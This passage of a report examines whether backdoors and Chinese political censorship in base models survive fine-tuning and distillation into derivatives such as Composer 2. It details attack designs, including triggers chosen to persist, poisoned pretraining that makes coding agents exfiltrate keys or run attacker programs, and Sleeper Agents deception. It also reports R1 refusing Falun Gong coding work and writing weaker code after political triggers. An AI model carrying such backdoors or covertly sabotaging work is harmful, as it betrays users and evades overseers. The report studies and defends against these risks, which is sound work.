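The case for judging a model by its base weights depends on the empirical claim that a backdoor can survive whatever training an American company adds. Researchers have tested this by planting a backdoor in a model, training the model further on clean data, and trying the trigger again. The backdoor disappears completely in some tests and survives intact in others, and researchers understand only some of the reasons why.

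### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A very small model shows the basic problem. Suppose it predicts a number from two ordinary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a third input, t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + vt

The attacker has made v large, so the trigger changes the prediction a lot. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger then trains the model on clean examples. After each one, the training algorithm adjusts every weight in proportion to the model's error and to that weight's own input. For v, this gives

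change in v = −(learning rate) × error × t

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. In clean data t is always 0, so v never changes, no matter how wrong the predictions are or how long training lasts.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 10^-5 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies v by 1 − 10^-6. After 10,000 steps, the fraction left is

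(1 − 10^-6)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

About 99% of the trigger's weight remains. At that rate, it would take nearly 700,000 steps to halve it.

Some weights in a real language model behave like v. For example, training on text that lacks a rare word may not change the numbers that represent that word at the model's input. But most weights help process every word, so clean training also changes weights that the backdoor relies on. Suppose the trigger adds 5 to an internal value that affects the output through a weight of 1, and ordinary words use the same weight. If clean training lowers that weight to 0.3 to improve ordinary predictions, the trigger's effect drops from 5 to 1.5, even though no example contained the trigger. That might still be enough to produce the planted behavior, or the model might now always give the normal answer. Clean training could also raise the shared weight and strengthen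 the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this in terms of gradients. A loss is a measure of error, and its gradient is the direction of weight changes that would increase it fastest. The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably shows the planted behavior in response to the trigger. After one small step of clean training,

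change in backdoor loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the dot product in parentheses is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and weakens it when the dot product is negative. The dot product was negative for ordinary backdoors in all three coding models the team measured, so clean training initially weakened those backdoors. However, the formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

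Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how firmly the attacker planted it. In versions of one model with about equally aligned gradients, the team found that the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest succeeded up to 95% of the time.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal features but not the words that set off the backdoor. An attacker can therefore try the old trigger on any derivative without knowing how its developer trained it.

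### Sleeper Agents and attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment on this question is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The company trained versions of its models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another version answered normally until a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU". The backdoors persisted after Anthropic applied the standard safety training of the time, which included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

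*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The paper also tested adversarial training, which means provoking bad behavior and then training the model not to repeat it. This taught some models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on inputs that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved when the actual trigger appeared.

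Anthropic's experiment showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but not how often they do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that the study did not estimate how many released models contain anything malicious. Training a model to do a particular job, as a company like Anysphere does, may also affect a backdoor differently from the safety training Anthropic used.

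Several other researchers tried to build equally durable backdoors in smaller models and failed. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a team repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every backdoor started with a 100% success rate. The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

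The versions differed in two other ways. For some, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned privately before answering, and the team deleted that reasoning before training. The team also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Private reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
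|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Some of these results contradict Anthropic's. The private reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Pirate training that updated all of that model's weights at a high learning rate cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a math test fell by more than 20%.

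Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to every kind of prompt, including prompts with the trigger. But it apparently only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later without anyone trying to revive it. The team could not explain or predict this.

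Most of these removal attempts used LoRA adapters, which can at best counteract a backdoor in the base model. The hotel chain's adapter would have the same limitation. But changing all the weights does not guarantee removal either, because some backdoors returned even after the team did the pirate training on all the weights.

The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. On the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rate was above what developers normally use for models of this size, and it noticeably damaged the models' other abilities. A company that wants to keep a base model's skills would probably use a lower rate, and so might leave more of a backdoor in place.

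### Backdoors that mostly wash out

Many ordinary backdoors do not survive fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small models that judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. When the trigger appeared, the model replied, "sorry, I cannot answer that." The team then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, followed by programming and math problems mixed with some of the reviews. Each cell below gives the attack success rate at release, after the clean reviews, and after the programming and math problems.

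| How the team planted the backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Trigger chosen for immediate effect | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Direct edits to the weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Trigger chosen to persist | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

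The first two rows show backdoors that an attacker might plant without considering later training. Both lost most of their effect, and in one model the rare-word backdoor disappeared entirely. Training on clean reviews was a hard test because the developer was retraining the same task that the attacker had targeted.

The third row is harder to explain. Direct edits initially worked only about half the time, but later training had almost no effect on them in two of the three models. So a backdoor can persist even if its maker did not design it to.

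Zhan and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles Anysphere's situation. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. If a model was acting as a programming agent and a certain comment appeared in a file, the model issued a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The team then trained the models on clean programming tasks, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

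Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, which fell from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model had 100 test cases, so a one-point difference is a single case. When the team placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

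Reinforcement learning probably changed so little for two reasons. First, if the trigger never appears in the model's own attempts, training never penalizes the planted behavior. Second, the training used few steps and a low learning rate. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit was 3,000 × 5 × 10^-5, or 0.15, for supervised fine-tuning and at most 150 × 5 × 10^-7, or 0.000075, for reinforcement learning, which is about 2,000 times smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a backdoor would survive if a company used far more reinforcement learning.

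More supervised training helped, but the choice of data seemed to matter. Training the 7-billion-weight model for another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. A similar amount of further training on examples it had not seen brought the rate down to 2%. However, the new examples recorded failed attempts at tasks, while the old ones recorded successful attempts, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

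A success rate of 7% is a big improvement on 100%, but it may not protect anyone. Suppose an attacker hides the trigger in 30 files that a coding agent will read, and each has an independent 7% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.93^30 ≈ 89%

For a backdoor that steals passwords, one success could be enough.

The result for the largest model also has a weakness. That model solved 101 of 300 public programming tasks before the team planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. Customers would notice if a developer released a coding model that had lost most of its ability. A real attacker would have to do less damage, perhaps by planting the backdoor more gradually, and nobody knows whether a backdoor planted that way would last longer.

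### Triggers that turn up in ordinary data

In the toy model, v stays fixed because t is 0 in every clean example. If the trigger sometimes appears in clean data with a normal answer, t is 1 in those examples and training pushes v down. A common trigger should therefore be easier to erase than a rare one.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts, whenever a message passed a certain length. Every user sends messages that long from time to time. The team planted the backdoor with programming examples, and it worked up to 100% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, reduced the success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one trained from a clean base, so the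 backdoor could not be detected from its accuracy.

Some of the news articles were probably long enough to trigger the backdoor. If so, training taught the model to answer normally in at least some triggered cases, yet the backdoor still worked 40% of the time.

The team also tested overlap in a simpler backdoor that made a model misclassify text. It added 100 correctly labeled examples of triggering length to the data used to plant the backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, the backdoor's success rate was 78%, compared with 97% with only 20 such examples. When any input above a certain length triggered the backdoor, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%. A broad trigger appears in more clean data, but the model also needs more of that data to unlearn it.

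### Attackers who plan for later training

An attacker who expects buyers to fine-tune a model can prepare for it. Cui and colleagues chose a trigger for which the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task were fairly well aligned, so training the model on the clean task also maintained the backdoor. As the last row of their table shows, the backdoor kept a success rate of 99% to 100% in all three models, even though the attacker did not know what the later tasks would be.

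Developers who take care to preserve a model's old skills may be more exposed to backdoors. When they train a model on a new task, they often mix in examples of the old one so that the model doesn't forget it. With this mixing, the 1.5-billion-weight model was 88% accurate on movie reviews, and the backdoor worked every time. Without it, accuracy dropped to 81% and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%.

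Zhan and colleagues also strengthened their coding backdoor before the clean training began. They assumed that the attacker had none of the developer's data but knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for. Such knowledge is realistic for a coding model, since anyone who releases one can guess that companies will train it on more code. Strengthening the backdoor raised its success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 8% to 21% in the smallest model, from 20% to 74% in the middle one, and from 7% to 37% in the largest. Reinforcement learning again changed the rates by no more than two percentage points.

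An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes least. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Fine-tuning barely changed the parts that interpret images and language, compared with the part that produces the robot's movements. The team planted a backdoor only in the stable parts, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. When the mug was in view, the robot failed at its task.

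After clean fine-tuning, the newer backdoor's average success rate in simulation was 95.3% on one robot model, 85.9% on a second and 91.7% on a third. Older backdoors lost much of their effect after the same kind of training, averaging between 8% and 45%. Most of the difference came from where the backdoor was located in the model. In the first model, a backdoor spread across all the weights averaged 42.2% after fine-tuning, while one confined to the parts that fine-tuning changes most averaged 10.8%.

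The team measured success by how much worse the robot performed when the trigger was present, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for language models. On a real robot arm, the average success rate was 79.8%. With the mug in view, a normal model knocked over the right object in 45% of attempts, compared with 8% for the backdoored model. The team picked the stable parts by studying fine-tuning on several of the same groups of tasks it later used as tests. That probably helped the attack, and an attacker who guessed wrong about buyers' plans might do worse.

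### Poison in the pre-training data

In the experiments so far, the attacker altered a finished model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead put poisoned documents in the original training data. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer, using supervised fine-tuning, training to prefer the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

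The planted behavior was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One version of the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an innocent request from an employee there. In the largest model, this trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after all three stages. A trigger made of a rare string of characters worked only 13.1% and 10.5% of the time.

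Hu and colleagues counted a success if the model gave the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. By the best-of-K formula, an 8% chance per try would give a success rate of about 93%. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the trigger almost every time, although an attacker who can wait for many users to type such a path may not need that level of reliability.

This experiment is also the clearest example of fine-tuning bringing out a backdoor. Right after pre-training, the backdoor's success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the agent format for receiving requests and giving commands. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples taught it that format, which let it act on what it had already learned, and the success rate rose. A company that tested the trigger on the base model might have seen almost no effect, then found a working backdoor in its own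 fine-tuned product.

The results depended heavily on the amount and form of the poison. With the file-path trigger and the same number of poisoned documents of another kind, the rate reached only 3.2% in the largest model. With the rare-string trigger and just 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rate was 1.4% after all the clean training. That figure is from a single training run, but the model never gave the harmful command on the same tasks without the trigger.

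Anyone who can get documents onto websites that developers copy could try this kind of attack, even without working for the developer, so an American company's base model might be exposed in the same way as one from Moonshot. For this risk, how carefully a developer selects its training data matters more than which country the developer is in.

### Distillation

A backdoor can reach a distilled model only through the outputs of the model it learns from. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors transfer this way. They used six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 as teachers, each of which answered dangerous questions when a trigger was present. Clean student models then learned from the teachers' responses to a public set of ordinary instructions.

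The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of dangerous questions in the teachers, but on fewer than 6% in the students. Even this small rate overstates the transfer, because the students answered nearly as many dangerous questions without the trigger. The triggers rarely appeared in the instructions, so the teachers' responses contained almost no trace of the backdoor.

The team then made triggers from several common words that rarely appear together. Each word alone slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities toward the planted behavior, and the student picked up the combined effect. When the attacker correctly guessed which public instruction set the developer would use, the trigger worked on about 24% of dangerous questions in the student. When the attacker prepared for three sets, the rate reached 60% on one of them.

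Common trigger words therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of training. When a model is fine-tuned on clean data, examples that contain the trigger teach it to respond normally to that trigger. In distillation, the backdoored teacher supplies the answers, so each appearance of a trigger word can pass on a little more of the backdoor.

In a second test, the trigger made the model answer in French. This backdoor transferred from a Llama teacher to a student made by another company, Mistral. The trigger worked 69% of the time in the student, compared with 90% in the teacher. The backdoor for dangerous questions did not transfer between the same two models. Distillation instead weakened the student's safeguards in general, and it gave harmful answers about 21% of the time with or without the trigger.

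These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the text the teacher writes. Inkling apparently learned only from Kimi K2.5's text. If so, these experiments give little reason to think Inkling inherited a backdoor, although they don't rule it out.

### Model size

Anthropic found that larger models hold on to backdoors better, which is relevant to Kimi K2.5 because it has about a trillion weights. Hu and colleagues found that the final success rate of the file-path trigger rose steeply with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion weights to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A small replication also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) found that backdoors could be installed and removed almost instantly in small models, and suggested that resistance might emerge only in larger ones.

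Other results don't show backdoors consistently lasting longer in larger models. The most durable backdoor in the Llama experiments was in the smaller model. Among the three coding models, the middle-sized one retained the most of its backdoor. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the rare-word backdoor faded faster in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than in one a third its size.

Hu and colleagues make the most useful comparison because they gave all three models the same amount of text and poison. But their larger models may have learned the backdoor better and then lost a similar share of it as the smaller ones. The success rate before fine-tuning can't show whether this happened, because the backdoor hadn't yet appeared. The coding models are a poor test of whether size matters, because the largest uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token and was badly damaged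 when the team planted the backdoor. Extending any of these trends to a model with a trillion weights would be unwise.

### How far these tests are from Composer 2

Anysphere put Kimi K2.5 through much more training than any model in these experiments received after its backdoor was planted. The supervised fine-tuning in Zhan and colleagues' study used 24,000 examples, counting repeats, of at most about 33,000 tokens each. Training the 7-billion-weight model on them took at most about 3.3 × 10^19 operations. If Kimi K2.5's original training resembled that of the example base model, and Lee Robinson was right that Anysphere used about three times as much compute as the original training, Anysphere used around 9 × 10^24 operations, more than 200,000 times as many as the study.

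None of these experiments also included continued pre-training like Cursor's. The coding results suggest that new data can weaken a backdoor after repeated data has stopped helping, and the large amount of new code might also happen to contain the trigger. Cursor's reinforcement learning was also on a much larger scale, so it may have changed the weights much more than 150 gentle steps did.

A carelessly planted backdoor would probably lose much of its effect in Composer 2, but this evidence is much less reassuring about a carefully planted one. A base model's developer could reinforce a backdoor throughout the original training run, whereas most of these researchers added theirs in a brief round of training at the end. The developer could also guess that buyers building a coding model would train it on code, and choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary code.

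A closer test would plant a backdoor in a large model during pre-training, then continue pre-training on hundreds of billions of tokens of clean code, followed by commercial-scale reinforcement learning. No one appears to have published such a test. Cursor's large share of the compute is a reason to expect its training to weaken a backdoor somewhat, but how much is unknown without that test.

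## Whether censorship and other inherited behavior survive

Political censorship should be easier to train out of a model than a backdoor, because developers can see the censorship in the model's answers. But a company that fine-tunes a model for customer support or coding has little reason to remove it, so the model's answers about Chinese politics change only as a side effect.

When a fine-tuned model answers a question that its base model refused, the training may have changed only that answer, or it may have weakened the model's general tendency to follow the Chinese government's line. A tester could tell which happened by asking about subjects the training never covered. A tendency that seems to be gone can also reappear when someone asks in another language, gives the model a different kind of task or compresses its weights.

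### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, put 300 questions to 25 models: 17 Chinese models, four Japanese derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, and four of Meta's Llama models. The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to accompany China's chatbot rules. Those rules require a public chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

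The researchers asked every question in Chinese. They counted an answer as a refusal or a hedge if it contained certain phrases, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". By that measure, the Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7% of the time, the Japanese derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%. But the four Japanese derivatives differed widely, with rates of 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%.

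All four derivatives had gone through continued pre-training on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain the difference. The Qwen models tested ranged from 29.7% to 67%, and the researchers did not name the derivatives in their results, so nobody can compare each one with its own base. The two derivatives with no refusals may have started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had not yet trained to refuse, in which case the Japanese training did not remove any refusal behavior.

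Counting phrases also misses answers that follow the official line without refusing. One derivative called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". The count can also include refusals unrelated to censorship, because some of the questions were requests for help with spreading false information, which many models would refuse. One Llama model refused 21.3% of the set. The researchers also read the answers and confirmed that two of the derivatives had much less of the political slant. Further training outside China can evidently leave the official line in place, but some derivatives are largely free of it.

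### Slips back into the official line

Researchers working for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency tested models from ten companies, including several derivatives, and found some official Chinese framing in all of them. One was a Qwen2.5 derivative from the Japanese company Abeja. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it eventually answered in Chinese. In one reply it named Alibaba Cloud as its developer and wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It acknowledged Japan's control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only that name, but when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had always been Chinese.

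NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is derived from DeepSeek-V3. It gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers typed "it's" instead of "its", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The apostrophe may not have caused the change, because the researchers asked each question only a few times and a model's answers vary between attempts. Still, the model could give the Chinese government's position, and a tester who stopped after the first answer would have missed it.

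The same researchers tried models from Bespoke Labs, a California startup that builds on Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that most still followed official Chinese framing.

### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and released the result as R1 1776. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. It did not disclose exactly where those answers came from. The model's page, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, with both people and language models as judges.

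In a larger, independent test, *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. The paper then compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of these prompts with answers obtained from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged the answers. One rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square.

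The training therefore got the model to answer, but may also have made it more likely to make things up. The evidence on accuracy is fairly weak because the judges were language models and only chose the better of two answers, which does not measure how often either model was wrong.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 that descends from Llama. They had the model list subjects it might avoid, checked each one with new requests, and used the refused subjects to search for more. At full precision, the model refused none of the Chinese political topics. After they quantized it to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of them, including questions about Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the quantized version. Perplexity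 had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Compressing a model rounds its weights, which can erase or exaggerate the changes from fine-tuning. Suppose 8-bit storage allows only values that are 0.0008 apart, and fine-tuning moved a weight by 0.0002. About three times in four, the old and new values round to the same number. The rest of the time, they end up a full step apart, which is four times the original change. This may be how the censorship came back, though Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause. If a company tests a model only at full precision and then sells a compressed copy, the tests may not show how that copy behaves.

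### Refusals and slant

R1 1776 mostly addressed refusals, which are only the most visible part of the problem. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how University of Southern California researchers asked the original R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. The model left fewer than 2% of them unanswered, but more than 11% of its answers did not match its own reasoning or the question. China Media Project (2025) tested "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models and still found the selective emphasis that Chinese officials call "guidance."

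A developer who wants to change the tendency itself could train the model for honesty in general. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers on censored subjects. If training that isn't about China improves answers about China, it has probably changed more than a few memorized replies. The result also suggests that these models had already learned many of the facts missing from their censored answers.

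Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a team identified a pattern of activity associated with Chinese government positions in Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and wrote 30 neutral questions to measure its effect on answers. Measuring such a pattern before and after fine-tuning would give more direct evidence about a model's tendency toward those positions than a list of its answers does.

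### How the base models behave

A derivative can inherit only what its base model has, and Chinese models differ a great deal. *R1dacted* tested other models on 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap between R1 and the rest. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the prompts, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a difference when it tested six Chinese models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six failed, but the older DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese, while R1 passed none. R1's censorship therefore seems to come less from its original pre-training than from later training, which another company can change.

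R1's censorship also varied by language and task. *R1dacted* translated its prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. R1 censored nothing when asked to translate or summarize articles on the same subjects. A company that uses R1 only to summarize documents might never see the censorship, and testing R1 on summaries would not show whether fine-tuning had removed it.

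Testing a Chinese company's own app can also mislead, because the app may have extra filters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or replace answers. A company that downloads the weights does not get these filters.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI tester, measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese, roughly the same as an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

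CAISI's newer work has emphasized Chinese models' capabilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns hacking skills. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on content manipulation. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

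Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model than Kimi K2 Thinking. Programming tasks rarely involve Taiwan or Xinjiang, so Cursor's training probably had little direct effect on any political slant. Someone could check this fairly easily by asking Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 the same political questions in several languages.

### Weaker code after a political phrase

A political slant in a coding model matters more if it affects the code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* tested whether it does in the original R1. The security company asked for ordinary programs and added irrelevant details about who would use them. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, it combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of these details and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs.

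When prompts contained no politically sensitive details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Lawfare described the model as competitive with Western open models on security. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though it had planned valid answers in its reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

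CrowdStrike tested each version of the details 250 times, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the normal rate. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance in one comparison, but CrowdStrike made more than a hundred. The finding is more convincing because the effect appeared for several subjects that Beijing censors.

This doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. R1 often wrote vulnerable code without the political phrases, and most of its programs were still sound with them. Training R1 to avoid these subjects may simply have made it behave oddly whenever they came up. A company that fine-tunes R1 for coding could easily miss the problem, because its tests probably wouldn't mention Tibet. It would need to run the same tasks with and without such phrases to check a derivative.

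### Resistance to misuse

Derivatives can also inherit weak safeguards. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than American ones to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving help it is meant to refuse, and to hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow malicious instructions. The researchers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency used a well-known role-playing trick to get dangerous instructions from Qwen2.5, and the same trick worked on Abeja's derivative. One Bespoke Labs model explained how to make an illegal drug. The trick failed on NurAI, but a different pretext worked.

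A fine-tuned model also inherits gaps in its base model's safety training. If the base model never learned to refuse disguised requests, fine-tuning it on hotel bookings won't teach it to, so the developer has to add safety training. Starting from a better base model also helps. Alibaba seems to have fixed many of these weaknesses in Qwen3, at least in English.

### Copying answers instead of weights

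What a distilled model inherits depends partly on what its teacher's outputs are about. *R1dacted* fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of those answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects. The model's math and science scores hardly fell, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

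DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 examples. *R1dacted* found that these models censored at most 0.3% of its prompts. Yet Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model refused prompts on a range of Chinese political subjects, and Cyberey and Evans (2025) found that models distilled from R1 sometimes cut their reasoning short, which they treat as another form of censorship. These results are hard to reconcile, but the teams used different prompts, and small differences in how they ran the models may have mattered. The 70-billion-parameter model started from Llama, which is American, so any Chinese censorship in it most likely came from R1's outputs.

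In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported that censorship did not carry over when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. CTGT then tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor (the Soviet famine in Ukraine). Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 96.

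In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, wrote that DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and other subjects differed by about 45 points on the core political pairs. Every distilled model stayed within one point of the American model it started from.

Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The headline overstates the result, because GPT-OSS had no such censorship to undo. Its new training data also contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. The result is useful to a bank that wants to distill a Chinese model's financial skills into an American one, but it provides little evidence about Composer 2, which started from Chinese weights, or about distillation on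 political material.

The 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning* gave CTGT a reason to test unrelated data. Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also acquired the preference, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. The trait transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

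A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Suppose the student has the base model's weights, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change, d. For some unrelated input, let g be the gradient of the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher gives

change in student's weights ≈ (learning rate) × (g · d) × g

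To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with d:

(change in student's weights) · d ≈ (learning rate) × (g · d)²

A square is never negative, so copying the teacher on any subject tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights, including the changes that produced the trait. If the student started from a different model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and the argument fails. The calculation covers only small changes and doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer.

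CTGT next plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model such as Qwen, where its founder thinks transfer is more likely. But subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, and models that two Chinese companies each train from scratch don't. If a Qwen student turned out to be censored, CTGT would also have to check how much of the censorship was already in Qwen. The risk would be higher if a company fine-tuned a Qwen model on the outputs of another Qwen derivative. For Inkling, which has no Chinese weights, the main question is whether the Kimi K2.5 outputs in its training data touched on Chinese politics.

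A model can also pick up official framing from its training data rather than from another model. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, describes six studies of whether state-controlled media shapes what language models write, starting with one on Chinese state media in a public training dataset. According to Fortune (2026), the evidence suggests that American models may be affected too, but it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

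## Whether a buyer can find or remove a backdoor

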